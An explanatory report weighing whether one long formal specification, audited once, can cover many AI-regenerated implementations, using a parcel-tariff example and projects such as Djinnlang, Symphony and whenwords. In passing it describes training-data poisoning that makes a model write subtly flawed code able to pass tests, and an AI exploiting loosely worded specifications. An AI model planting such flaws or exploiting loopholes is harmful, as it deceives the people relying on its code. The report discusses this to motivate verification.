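# When One Large Specification Repays Its Cost Across Many AI-Generated Implementations

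## What a specification is and why it may be as long as the code

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do, and people judge the code against it. Now that AI systems write code faster than anyone can read it, a person could check the specification instead and leave a machine to check that the code satisfies it. But a complete specification of a complicated program may be no shorter than the program, in which case the person saves no reading. One reply is that AI systems will write the same program many times, in new languages, for new machines and with faster algorithms, while the person checks the specification only once. How good that reply is depends on how often people rewrite software without changing what it does, and on how much their specifications leave out or get wrong.

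### Specifications, implementations and conformance

The newsletter essay *What is a "Specification"?* (Computer Things, 2021) defines a specification as a collection of statements that determine whether a system is correct. For a function that returns the largest number in a set, it gives two statements: the result is a member of the set, and no member of the set is larger. Neither statement specifies how to find the number, so a programmer could sort the set and take the last element, or go through it and remember the largest number so far. Each of those programs is an implementation, meaning runnable code intended to satisfy the specification.

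A specification is formal when its author writes it in a language with exact mathematical meaning, which is easy to do for the two statements about the largest number. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on getting AI models to write formal specifications, adds that a formal specification defines correct behavior for all valid inputs. Even the small example falls short of this, as the newsletter acknowledges, because an empty set has no largest number and the two statements give no answer for it.

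An implementation M conforms to, or satisfies, a specification S if and only if S permits every behavior of M. This is the standard definition, given in *cs326 specification* (2020), lecture slides from a Williams College programming course. In symbols, M conforms to S when B(M) ⊆ P(S), where B(M) is the set of things M can do and P(S) is the set of things S permits.

The essay *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* describes a specification as a set of possible implementations, of which any actual program is one member. Its example is a request for a tool that converts miles to kilometers. Programs that multiply by 1.6 and by 1.609 both satisfy the request but give different answers. A gap that lets conforming implementations behave differently is an underspecification. A specification can also leave open choices that don't affect the result. Course notes from MIT's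 *6.005 — Software Construction* specify a search function that requires the wanted value to occur exactly once in a list. An implementation that searches from the front always returns the same position as one that searches from the back, because there is only one to find.

### Tests and proofs

The easy way to check whether a program conforms to its specification is to run it against a conformance suite, a fixed set of tests that any implementation should pass. But a program can pass the tests and still be wrong. Computer Things illustrates this with a single test, that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3. A function that returns the largest absolute value passes, but given −5 and 2 it returns 5, which is not in the set. A second test would catch this mistake but could miss others. A good suite also doesn't guarantee that implementations will pass it. YAML, a common format for configuration files,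 has a very detailed specification and a conformance suite, yet the vast majority of its implementations still do not fully conform, according to Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026).

A machine-checked proof covers all inputs. The prover treats the input as an unknown and derives, by rules of logic, that the output satisfies the specification whatever the input is, rather than running the program on examples. A separate program, the proof checker, then confirms every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this makes AI systems safe to use for writing proofs, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of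 the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and on 27 percent in Lean, a language used mainly for mathematics. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

### Why people would rather read the specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, observes that AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, and that errors in the code are easy to miss because it compiles and often passes a few tests. Many developers now accept it with little or no reading. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes a worse case, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that whatever the model writes contains subtle flaws. The attacker can study the tests beforehand and design flaws that pass them, and ordinary code review does not reliably catch those flaws either. A proof that the code conforms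 to its specification would rule out any flaw that violates the specification.

So the human effort shifts to auditing the specification, which means reading it and judging whether it expresses what its author intended. No verifier can do this. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list-sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so the proof succeeds. Only someone who knows what sorting is for will notice that the author forgot to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

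A short specification is easy to audit, but it can leave much of a program's behavior unspecified. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI system write a program for money transfers and treated the code as "regenerable output" that nobody needs to read line by line. The central requirement was that no transfer changes the total amount of money in all accounts. Adding scheduled and recurring transfers increased the program from 106 lines to 265, but this requirement and its proof did not change.

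Requiring only that the total amount of money stay constant leaves out much of what a bank needs. A program that refuses every transfer would meet that requirement. When the AI system wrote out the operations in formal notation, it left out the condition that the source account must belong to the user making the transfer, so the specification permitted one customer to spend another's money. The proof did not expose the omission, because the total stays the same whoever owns the accounts, and Farchi found it by reading. To rule out theft as well as vanishing money, the specification needs another clause, plus one more for each further thing the bank cares about.

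### The size floor

The complexity of a program's intended behavior sets a rough minimum length, the size floor, for any complete specification of it. If the specification neither mentions a special case nor implies how to treat it, an implementation that ignores the case conforms just as well as one that handles it. Somebody therefore has to write down every intended special case somewhere, and moving it from the code to the specification does not get rid of it. Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, explains why there are so many special cases. Much of the complexity in software is arbitrary, unlike the messy phenomena behind which physicists can hope to find simple laws. It comes from the human institutions and other systems that the program has to fit, so redesigning the software alone cannot remove it.

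The minimum length of a specification for a real program is less certain. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) measures it by Kolmogorov complexity, which here means the length of the shortest program that can take any program as input and return whether it satisfies the specification. The paper reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code. The examples given are long documents, such as the standards for web pages, but nobody has shown that shorter ones are impossible.

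A specification's minimum length also depends on the behavior it describes, not on the code. Sorting takes two requirements, that the output is in the right order and that it contains the same items as the input, however long a fast sorting program becomes. Code can also be longer than its specification because of routine implementation work. Computer Things lists eleven steps a real program takes to save one value, including logging, finding a database connection and running hooks, while the specification needs only the step of updating the value. The minimum length matters most for programs that are long because they contain many rules.

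This report's running example is an invented program, a parcel carrier's calculator that takes a parcel's weight, size, contents, destination and service class and returns the shipping price. The tariff has 400 rules. One adds a surcharge for parcels of 30 kilograms or more, another waives it for sea freight to islands, and a third restores it in December. The rules came out of negotiations with customers, customs offices and a trade union, and can't be derived from a general principle, so the specification and the code both have to contain every rule. At about ten lines per rule, each is about 4,000 lines long.

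Better notation will not shorten the specification much. Suppose each of the tariff's 400 rules contains one amount, which the carrier picks freely from 1,000 possibilities. There are then 1,000⁴⁰⁰ possible tariffs. Any notation that can distinguish them all needs, for nearly all of them, about 400 × log₂ 1,000 bits, or roughly 4,000, for the amounts alone. The conditions attached to the amounts need more. This is not a lot of text, but it grows in proportion to the number of rules, and the requirement applies to both the specification and the code.

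*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) uses a 926-word specification and recommends staying under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. If the tariff specification averages eight words a line, it is 32,000 words long. Reading it at the same pace would take more than five hours, not counting time spent comparing rules with the contracts behind them.

The calculator also shows how hard it is to write a complete specification. Suppose one rule adds a fuel surcharge of 7 percent, and a customer sends three parcels at 3.35 euros each. One program rounds the surcharge for each parcel and charges three times 0.23, or 0.69 euros, while another rounds once for the whole shipment and charges 0.70. If the specification has no rule about rounding, both programs conform, and the carrier's invoices depend on which one it runs.

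Testing would also leave gaps. Parcel weights in whole grams up to 40 kilograms, combined with 10,000 postal codes, give 400 million combinations from those two inputs alone. An implementation that applies the heavy-parcel surcharge from 30,001 grams instead of 30,000 will pass any test suite that doesn't include a parcel of exactly 30 kilograms.

### Four reasons to write the calculator again

Brooks noticed that successful software changes because users think of new uses for it and because it outlives the machines it was written for. Only the first requires a change to the specification. When counting how often one specification is reused, it helps to distinguish four cases.

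| Kind of reuse | What happens to the tariff calculator | The specification |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | New code in the same language replaces the old code | Can stay as it is |
| Port | The carrier wants the same prices on its drivers' handheld scanners | Can stay as it is |
| Optimization | New code returns the same prices in a tenth of the time | Can stay as it is |
| New version | The carrier abolishes the December rule | Has to change |

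"Can" is the right word for the first three. The scanners may lose their network connection on the road, and if the fuel surcharge depends on today's oil price, someone has to decide what the calculator should do when it can't get that price. That decision adds a new rule, which makes the port a new version.

According to Computer Things, a test counts as a specification only if it changes exactly when the requirements change. The same criterion applies to the tariff document. If a pure optimization forces an edit to it, the document probably contained something that was never a requirement, such as the order in which the old program looked up its rules.

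If a specification is complete, then by definition a new version of the program requires a change to it. A specification that fixes every price, for example, must change whenever a price does. Farchi's one-sentence requirement did not have to change when a new version added scheduled transfers, because it left so much unspecified that the new feature altered nothing it covered.

### The reply

*Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* treats code as a throw-away by-product and the specification as the thing worth keeping. The specification's owner hands it to a succession of implementers. This idea is the basis of the reply to the size floor. The tariff specification is as long as the code and will stay that long, but the human work it requires is done once, and every later implementation that leaves it unchanged reuses that work. Spreading the work this way is usually called amortization, and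 the share for each implementation is the total divided by the number of implementations. If ten implementations share the 4,000 lines, that averages 400 lines of human reading per implementation, whereas an audit of the code would have required reading 4,000 lines each time.

This division does not shorten the specification, and somebody still has to read all 4,000 lines before the first implementation can go into use. It also assumes that a machine checks whether each new implementation conforms to the specification. Farchi acknowledges that the banking study did not include this check. Its proofs concern the specification, and the study relied on trusting the AI system to translate that specification into code correctly. Without a machine check, people have to read the code themselves, which eliminates the saving.

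The reply can hold even if a sufficiently detailed specification is itself a kind of code, as Haskell for all argues. But it requires a specification that stays the same while the implementations change. If six of the ten implementations are for new versions of the tariff, the carrier has edited the specification six times, and someone has had to audit each edit along with any other rules it affected.

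## The case for writing one specification and regenerating the code

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on machine-checked proofs about software, wrote *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* to persuade programmers to stop treating finished code as scarce. He expects that in a few years, repeatedly rewriting a large code base will cost about as much as a software subscription does now. A company could then regenerate its code from the specification instead of editing it. If someone invented a faster algorithm, the company would regenerate the programs that could use it. If researchers discovered a new way for programs to leak secrets, the company would add a rule against the leak to its specifications, audit only that rule, and regenerate everything.

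Chlipala compares this to compilers. Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions by hand, but now a compiler produces them from a higher-level language and hardly anyone reads them. He expects the same to happen to code in languages such as Python, so that a company's old code loses most of its value and its specifications become the asset. He points out in a follow-up, *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, that database queries already work this way. A query in SQL, the usual language for databases, describes which records the user wants, and the database engine works out how to find them. Programmers save the query but not the engine's plan for running it.

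### A rival writes the program

Chlipala uses a thought experiment to illustrate how precise a specification must be before its owner can accept any program that meets it. A government regularly hires software contractors who are bitter competitors. It pays one contractor to write a specification and a rival to write the program. The rival may deliver anything that meets the specification, however unhelpful, so the first contractor assumes the least charitable reading of every clause and writes defensively. If the resulting specification holds up, the government can give it to one hostile contractor after another and safely use whatever they deliver.

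Suppose the parcel carrier tries this with its tariff, which has no rule about rounding. A friendly programmer would choose one rounding method and use it throughout. A rival could choose a method at random for each order, so that the fuel surcharge on the same three parcels is 0.69 euros in the morning and 0.70 in the afternoon. If the carrier adds a rounding rule, the rival could deliver a calculator that takes a week to return a price. If the carrier then adds a time limit, the rival could deliver one that also copies customers' addresses to the rival's sales department. The carrier has to add a clause to prevent each trick, so a specification written for a hostile programmer is longer than one written for a friendly one. But the carrier no longer has to trust whoever writes the code, and the added clauses also rule out the same faults when a programmer introduces them by accident.

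Somebody also has to decide whether each delivery meets the specification. If the specification is in English, the rival can argue about what the words mean, and a person has to settle the argument each time. Chlipala's example is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which adds keywords with exact meanings to ordinary sentences. Its rule for a vending machine is that WHILE inventory of a product remains, WHEN a customer presses the button and inserts the price, the machine SHALL dispense one. The capitalized words are precise, but the rest is still English. It isn't clear whether a can jammed in the chute counts as inventory, and an AI system could misread the phrase or exploit it. People also have to look for mistakes when tools expand such sentences into more detailed requirements, often in several steps, and this uses up the attention that regeneration is supposed to save.

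A formal language fixes the meaning of the clauses in a specification but does not supply missing ones. The vending-machine rule covers only exact payment, so a machine that takes two euros for a €1.50 drink and dispenses nothing would satisfy the rule in any notation.

### A checker that is sometimes wrong

One reader of the essay thought Chlipala was too strict about checking. Traditional verifiers almost never accept a wrong program, the reader wrote, but they can handle only a limited range of requirements. Language models make more mistakes but can judge a much wider range. The reader suggested that people could keep the formal tools for critical software and elsewhere use a language model to check code against a less formal specification. If the same model also wrote the specification, it might interpret the wording quite predictably.

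Chlipala agreed that where security is not at stake, people may be happy with a checker that is right most of the time, even if it sometimes lets a bug through. But he disputed that formal tools are so limited. Proof assistants such as Lean can in principle verify any correct program, as long as a person or an AI system finds the proof, and checking a finished proof is easy. He prefers methods that build the proof along with the code.

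Frequent regeneration makes a checker's mistakes matter more. Suppose the carrier regenerates its calculator 100 times, with an independent 1 percent chance each time that a faulty version gets past the checker. The probability that at least one faulty version gets through is about 63 percent, compared with 1 percent if the carrier writes the calculator only once. A fallible checker may still be good enough for a program whose errors are easy to correct, but it is a poor safeguard against the hostile contractor, who could keep submitting programs until one passes.

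### One audit for every implementation

The argument for reading the specification instead of the code has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't carefully read all the code that AI systems write.
2. AI systems can produce another implementation cheaply.
3. A proof checker can confirm that the new implementation conforms to the specification without anyone reading the code or the proof.
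4. So one audit of the specification serves every implementation generated from it.

In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, Hickey (2026) assumes that attention is scarce and contrasts an engineer auditing 5,000 lines of generated code with one auditing a 25-line specification. He estimates that reading only specifications would reduce the attention needed for review by more than 90 percent. Nobody has measured this yet, and the first planned measurement uses line counts as a stand-in for attention. Most of the reduction in his example also comes from the specification being so short, which does not help the parcel carrier.

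The assumption that generation is cheap is easier to test. In Hickey's experiment on five Rust components, asking an AI agent to specify and verify its own code always cost more than asking for the code alone. It cost less than 1.4 times as much for three components and at most 2.9 times as much for the others. The experiment used one model and small programs, but costs like these are modest next to an engineer's time. Unlike the audit, they recur with every regeneration.

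A proof can pass a proof checker and still establish very little, so Hickey puts automatic checks before human review. One rejects proofs that contain unproved assumptions. Another looks for at least one input that meets the specification's conditions, since a program trivially satisfies a rule that never applies. A third plants bugs in the code and confirms that the proof then fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not rule out the bug. Some of these checks already run daily on a public code repository, but much of Hickey's larger system is only a proposal. He insists that engineers must then stop reading the code, because reading both the code and the specification would make verification a burden.

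*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* demonstrates regeneration at a small scale. Claude Code, an existing AI coding tool, wrote a first agent from the 926-word specification, and that agent then wrote a second one from the same text. Martin Monperrus, who ran the experiment, concludes that engineers should review and keep the specification and treat the code as a build product. He also warns that an error in the specification spreads to every generation. He checked both agents by hand, so the experiment supports the premise that generating code takes little effort, but not the premise that a machine can check it.

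Monperrus also describes Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM that publishes only a specification and leaves the code to whoever wants to generate it. The specification is about 34,900 words long, slightly longer than the carrier's tariff specification. He takes Attractor as evidence that long specifications are workable, but says it is still unclear how well the method scales, since a longer text can contain contradictions that appear only when several rules interact.

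### A language model inside the compiler

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a compiler that generates both code and proofs. A programmer using the Djinnlang language writes only constraints. To specify the largest number in a list, the programmer needs the two statements given earlier and the condition that the list is not empty. A conventional program translates these constraints into Dafny, with blanks for the code and the proofs. A language model fills in the blanks, and the Dafny verifier accepts the result or sends it back with error messages.

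The model also has to prove that the specification leaves it no choice of output. Let pre(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and q(x, o) that the specification allows output o for x. The model must prove

∀x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

and

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ ∃o: q(x, o).

No permitted input may have two different acceptable outputs, and every permitted input must have at least one. A tariff without a rounding rule would fail the first requirement, because 0.69 and 0.70 euros would both be acceptable. A sorting specification that didn't require the output to contain the original items would fail it too. A contradictory specification would fail the second. A tariff with 70 percent where the carrier meant 7 would meet both requirements, and only an audit could catch the error.

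Chlipala would leave implementers somewhat more freedom. He argues that a specification should not require answers in a particular order if users don't care about the order, because that could rule out a faster data structure. He also warns that when outputs are left open, the program's choices can leak secrets, so he suggests keeping the freedom inside components where users can't observe it. Similarly, a Djinnlang programmer can define a loose relation, such as "is a rearrangement of", and use it within a function whose output is fully determined.

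Henniger and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each implement the same three specifications and then make their programs faster without changing the specifications. Each specification therefore has four conforming implementations, an original and a faster version from each model, and their lengths vary widely.

| Program | Lines of specification | Lines in the shortest implementation | Lines in the longest implementation |
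|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 448 |
| File compressor | 81 | 72 | 545 |
| Virtual machine | 166 | 187 | 1,440 |

The shortest implementations are about as long as their specifications. The longest are Claude's optimized versions, which fits Chlipala's expectation that code is longest relative to its specification where programmers work hardest on speed. Someone auditing all four implementations of the virtual machine, a program that runs other programs, would have read 2,243 lines of code, compared with 166 lines for the specification, which did not change.

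The Djinnlang compiler is a larger example with a less favorable ratio of specification to code. From a 4,088-line specification, GPT-6 Astra produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. For a single implementation, someone who read the specification instead of the code would read only about an eighth fewer lines, so most of the benefit would have to come from regenerating the compiler. The team could probably have made the specification shorter, but they deliberately repeated requirements so that the verifier could find inconsistencies. Failed proofs exposed four mistakes while the team was still drafting the specification.

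Regeneration at this standard can be slow and expensive. The compiler took several days and an estimated 1,950 dollars at list prices. Claude needed 6.3 hours and 236 dollars for the first version of the file compressor, while GPT-6 Astra needed 23 minutes and about 9 dollars. Astra's version was proved correct, but it crashed on every timed workload because it ran out of a type of working memory that the specification doesn't mention. Even after optimization, Astra's Sudoku solver took 47.8 seconds on hard puzzles that Claude's solved in 0.13. Henniger and colleagues plan to let programmers specify limits on running time. For now they recommend Djinnlang especially for programs that people write once and depend on for a long time. That differs from the routine rewriting Chlipala describes, for which he considers language models too slow. He hopes for faster generators based on logic.

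### What GeneXus had already done

Companies were regenerating business software from a description they maintained decades before language models could write code. GeneXus, a development tool from the Uruguayan company Artech, dates from 1988. Its users describe the data they work with, and the tool designs the database and generates the programs. *Knowledge-Based Development* (Gonda and Jodal, 2007), written by the tool's creators, gives an example in which a user lists the fields of an invoice and adds rules, such as rejecting an invoice if the customer's debt exceeds the credit limit. When the description changes, GeneXus updates the database and the programs to match.

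Customers could also reuse the description when the technology changed. Gonda and Jodal (2012) say in *GeneXus Philosophy* that customers could take applications developed ten years earlier for text screens on a central computer and regenerate them for Java or Microsoft's .NET. Some of these applications had more than 500 database tables. The reply to the size floor relies on this kind of port, although the evidence comes from the company selling the tool.

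GeneXus could do this because it kept to business systems, which consist largely of forms, records and calculations on them. Even there, the first version generated only about 70 percent of the programs a customer needed, and people had to write the rest by hand. When customers wanted those programs generated too, Artech added a procedural language, in which developers spell out the steps. By 1992, according to Gonda and Jodal, the tool generated all of a customer's code, but they admit that writing procedures is less productive than describing data. The invoice still requires some of this work because its discount formula calls a "discount calculation function", and somebody has to write the rules inside that function, where the parcel carrier's 400 tariff rules would belong.

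GeneXus is one example of model-driven engineering, in which developers maintain a model of a system and generate code from it. For *The state of practice in model-driven engineering*, Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more. They found that developers rarely generated whole systems, though they did generate key parts. *Model-Driven Development Challenges and Solutions* reports that the method is common in products for cars, telecommunications and banking, and that companies succeeded mainly with languages made for their own domain. Such a language is compact because its designers built the domain's common assumptions into it, but those assumptions don't hold outside the domain. Good models are also hard to write, and according to *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?* (2026), fewer and fewer professionals can write them.

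Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*, sees language models as a way to move beyond these narrow domains, since they can work from a mixture of English, tests and formal rules. He tried this by having a model generate programs repeatedly from frozen specifications. But language models lack the guarantee that came with a fixed generator. GeneXus always translated the same input model in the same way, so its makers could correct a translation error once for everyone. A language model may make a new error each time, so its output needs a separate check.

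GeneXus also had to solve the problem of stored data. A regenerated program may organize its database differently and be unable to read last year's invoices, so GeneXus generated the data conversion along with the new program. Chlipala's solution is to make the old database format part of the next version's specification and have the generator either keep that format or convert the data. This works, but one implementation's choice of format can become a requirement for the next, and the specification grows even though the users have asked for nothing new.

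### Requirements in an economy of programs

If programmers no longer write code, finding out what users want becomes a larger share of their work. In *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy*, Chlipala predicts that this will get easier as more users are programs. People often can't explain what they need in enough detail, but a program must have an exact meaning for a computer to run it, so another program can examine what it requires. Chlipala imagines clusters of AI agents that deal mostly with one another, where only a few agents deal with people. When an agent inside a cluster needs new software, it can copy the relevant requirements from its own specification.

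He gives the example of an agent that often raises numbers to a power and notices that the power is 13 half the time. The agent can request a faster function for that case alone, and the definition of the general function already specifies what the faster one must do. Web browsers are a more familiar example, since published standards already specify in great detail how a browser should display a page.

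One risk of regeneration could also be smaller when a program's users are other programs. Users come to depend on behavior that nobody promised, such as the order in which a program lists its results, and a regenerated version may change that behavior. A developer with access to the code of those other programs could check a new version against all of them before release. Chlipala has no comparable solution for human users and calls the problem a research question.

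The prediction depends on AI agents whose goals other programs can read. Chlipala acknowledges that today's most popular AI systems don't meet this condition, because they consist of learned numbers with little visible structure. He would prefer other designs. He also expects that specifying what a whole economy of agents should do for people will remain at least as hard as gathering requirements is now. The parcel carrier would still have to negotiate its tariff with people.

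Another reader doubted that the clusters would stay orderly. The reader argued that the world is becoming more standardized but also more convoluted and surprising, and that shared standards take constant work to maintain. Chlipala concedes in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* that generating code from exact specifications may stop being practical beyond some level of complexity. He speculates that AI systems might respond by building simpler environments for themselves, because they could reason about those more efficiently.

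## The case that a precise specification costs as much as code and changes with it

Gabriella Gonzalez, who writes the programming blog Haskell for all, would set that level of complexity much lower than Chlipala does. In a March 2026 essay, *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough to generate a program is already a program, an idea taken from a comic strip. Gonzalez blames two misconceptions for the popularity of generating code from specifications.

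Gonzalez argues that anyone who makes English precise enough for an agent to follow reliably ends up writing code, or something very like it. This contradicts the belief that specification documents are simpler than the corresponding code. People who hold that belief imagine engineers as managers who write documents and hand them to a team of AI agents, which makes sense only if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it. Gonzalez's argument goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who doubted that instructing machines in everyday language would make people's lives simpler. He pointed out that Greek mathematics got stuck because mathematicians worked in words and pictures, and that modern mathematics needed symbols. A programming language is a notation of this kind, and someone who gives it up for English still has to be just as precise.

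The other misconception is that writing a specification must involve more thought than writing code. Gonzalez agrees that it should. People traditionally wrote specifications first so that they would look at a project critically before they were busy building it. But specifications "were never meant to be time-saving devices," Gonzalez writes, and when a company adopts them to deliver faster, nobody has time for this critical look and the result may only resemble a specification.

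### The Symphony test

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, a program that OpenAI released as an English specification with one implementation in Elixir. Symphony watches a team's task board and starts an AI coding agent on every open task. OpenAI invites readers to have their own agent build it in any programming language.

Much of the specification resembles code. It lists the fields of each stored record with their types, and it includes startup steps in pseudocode. One section repeats earlier settings, deliberately, so that a coding agent can implement them quickly. The rule for how long to wait after a failed run is a formula:

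delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300,000) milliseconds

Symphony therefore waits 10 seconds after the first failure, 20 after the second and 40 after the third, up to a default maximum of five minutes. In any language, a programmer would write almost the same line as the specification does. This rule is an example of the size floor, and the parcel carrier's surcharges would look much the same.

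Gonzalez then accepted the invitation and asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell. The program had several bugs, which Gonzalez had to prompt Claude to fix. Once the error messages were gone, Gonzalez asked the program to create an empty Git repository, which a person can do with one command. The agent ran silently and made no progress.

The specification is about one-sixth as long as the Elixir code. Gonzalez already considers that long, and expects that closing the remaining gaps would make it grow like the map in Borges's story, which was as large as the empire it showed. But the ratio comes from a specification that had just failed, so we can't infer from it how long an adequate one would be. The test was also a single attempt with a single agent. Some readers objected that agents do better in more common languages than Haskell, and Gonzalez replied that an agent with this weakness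 cannot generalize beyond its training data. If he is right, the failure is partly the agent's. Either a missing rule or a careless implementer can produce a broken program, and telling which is responsible requires checking, for each bug, whether the specification permitted it. Gonzalez does not do this in the essay.

### OpenAI's account

Six weeks later, *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reported a better result. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had built the Elixir implementation of Symphony in one attempt, and the team went on revising both the code and the specification. They also had Codex implement Symphony in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They write that it "succeeded in every language" but don't explain how they judged success. Their result is compatible with Gonzalez's because they used another agent and other languages, and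 already knew how the program should behave.

Symphony's developers built five more versions to find ambiguities in the specification and simplify the system. Alex Kotliarskyi, who built Symphony, writes in the blog post *Building Symphony* that the specification began as a description extracted from working code. Kotliarskyi then had Codex implement it in one language after another, evaluated each result and fixed the gaps.

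Some of the specification's rules were not obvious to the team at the start. One limits how many turns a model gets before Symphony restarts the conversation, because a model can otherwise repeat itself indefinitely because of what is already in the conversation. It is hard to imagine anyone writing that rule before seeing this happen. So there is good evidence that people revised the specification because of what they learned from implementations. But neither account gives the number of revisions, and the fifth extra language may have needed far fewer revisions than the first.

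OpenAI left other gaps deliberately. Each implementation decides when an agent needs a person's approval, so one version of Symphony may run every command the agent proposes while another pauses for approval. Kotliarskyi sees this freedom as an invitation to adapt the program. A developer called logicalicy did so in a TypeScript version, *Symphony*, which works with GitHub and Claude Code instead of the task board and agent that OpenAI used. The developer lists 20 extensions to the core specification, including a spending limit for each task and an emergency stop. Most of these are new features, so they don't show that OpenAI's specification was wrong. But they made the project a new version with its own, longer specification rather than a plain port.

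### High cost and constant change are different objections

The amortization reply is fully compatible with Gonzalez's main point. If writing the tariff specification takes as much work as writing the calculator, the carrier does the work twice for its first implementation and relies on later ones to make up for the extra effort. People who disagree with Gonzalez about what a specification is still accept that writing one takes skill. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* rejects the comic strip's equation of such a spec with code, but grants that programmers will still have to write the specifications. It cites Cucumber, a tool meant to let business staff write formal specifications, as a failed attempt to do without programmers.

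The reply would fail, however, if people had to revise the specification whenever they revised the code. Chad Fowler, a software developer who favors regeneration, writes in *When Does a Specification Become a Program* (2026) that if people have to repeat every implementation decision in the specification by hand, "we've created two codebases and called one a specification." The carrier would have to audit each edit against all ten of its implementations, and the earlier ones might no longer conform to the edited specification.

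A specification that is long or hard to write doesn't necessarily change whenever the code does. A 4,000-line tariff, for example, can stay the same for years. Gonzalez's essay is about cost and reliability, and the Symphony test involved only one implementation, so the test can't show how often later implementations would require changes to the specification.

*Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, a survey of tools for writing specifications before code, distinguishes teams that delete the specification once the code exists from teams that keep editing it and teams that edit only the specification. Teams that delete the specification don't have to maintain it, but they also can't reuse it for later implementations. The survey also found that the makers of these tools are often vague about how to maintain a specification over time.

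### A library with no code

The clearest small trial of one specification with many implementations is whenwords, a software library Drew Breunig released in January 2026. It turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago", and it contains no code. Users download a specification of about 500 lines, a file of tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and a short prompt to paste into a coding agent. The prompt instructs the agent to write five functions in the user's language and run the tests until all pass. In *All You Need is Specs* (2026), Breunig reports that Claude did this in one attempt in every language tried: Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash. The library also has a version in Excel formulas. Breunig counted 125 tests at the release and, in a talk two months later, about 750.

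Breunig had doubts about larger programs from the beginning. Suppose a user finds a bug in the Elixir version and adds a line to the specification to prevent it. The new line could break the versions in Ruby or Bash, or a version that another company's agent writes. Checking 20 languages with four coding agents would take 80 builds and, at 750 tests each, produce 60,000 test results. Machines can run the builds and tests, and a person still has only one new line to audit, but even a one-line revision now takes a lot of computing. Support is also harder because each customer has different generated code, so the maintainer may be unable to reproduce a customer's bug. Breunig noted that the database SQLite has 51,445 tests and ruled out building on a database that existed only as a specification.

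A month after the release, *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (Breunig, 2026) described a correction from a contributor, Mathias Lafeldt. The specification required agents to round up in several situations, but three tests required rounding down, so any program that passed all the tests broke the written rule. Unlike the parcel carrier, which had no rule about rounding, whenwords had two that conflicted. This shows that a short, popular specification can need repair after several successful implementations, but not that new implementations cause revisions, because a careful reader could have found the contradiction without them.

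By then larger teams were trying the same method. The company Vercel was rebuilding Bash, a program for running typed commands, in TypeScript, and another company, Pydantic, was writing a new Python interpreter in Rust. Breunig noticed that such projects nearly always copied existing software because they could borrow its tests, and writing tests is the hardest part of starting. This supports the amortization reply, since someone else has already written much of the specification and porting Bash to TypeScript gives nobody a reason to change what Bash does. Still, both projects were unfinished, and Malte Ubl, who created Vercel's version of Bash, warned that after a quick port "now you have to take care of it."

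### Decisions that go back into the specification

In March 2026 Breunig gave a talk about the project, published as *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (2026), and said of the original idea, "I got this wrong." Breunig had pictured a one-way process in which an agent turns a specification and tests into code. In the talk, Breunig replaced this with a triangle of specification, tests and code. The specification determines which tests and code to write, and the tests check the code. But whoever writes the code, person or agent, also makes decisions that the specification doesn't cover. Those decisions should go back into the specification and lead to new tests.

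The parcel carrier's port to handheld scanners already needed a rule for a missing oil price, and it needs another for when a driver leaves the weight blank. Unless someone adds that rule to the specification, one implementation may return no price and the next may use the maximum weight the service allows.

Breunig's evidence for the loop is experience with a small library and a reading of public discussions about larger ones. Contributors wrote threads of 20 comments about the right way to implement something, even where the goal was to run Python correctly and the tests already existed. These threads show that implementers face open questions. Breunig does not report how many of the answers changed what a user would see, and only those that did belong in a specification of behavior.

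The same difficulty affects Plumb, a tool that Breunig wrote to keep the three parts of the triangle consistent. When a programmer saves a set of changes, Plumb compares the new code with the old, reads the programmer's conversations with the agent, and lists the decisions it finds. It blocks the save until the programmer has reviewed them, then adds the approved ones to the specification. In Breunig's use, one such decision was to have Plumb update the specification once for a whole group of decisions rather than separately for each. That is probably a matter of speed and cost, and a future version could reasonably do it the other way. A specification that collects such choices will change nearly as often as the code, and it will also forbid implementations that users would have been happy with. Breunig's specification has already grown long enough to need splitting up.

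Fowler suggests sorting these decisions by asking whether the information would have to survive if someone threw this implementation away and generated another. The answer about blank weights would, but the answer about grouped updates probably would not. Fowler's example is a database query with an odd instruction telling the database which index to use. An agent that regenerates the program might drop the instruction as clutter, and the query could become very slow. Copying the instruction into the specification would prevent this but would tie every later implementation to one technique. Fowler would instead record the requirement behind it, that 95 percent of these queries must finish within 100 milliseconds at the company's actual data volume. Later programmers could then meet the limit however they liked without changing the specification.

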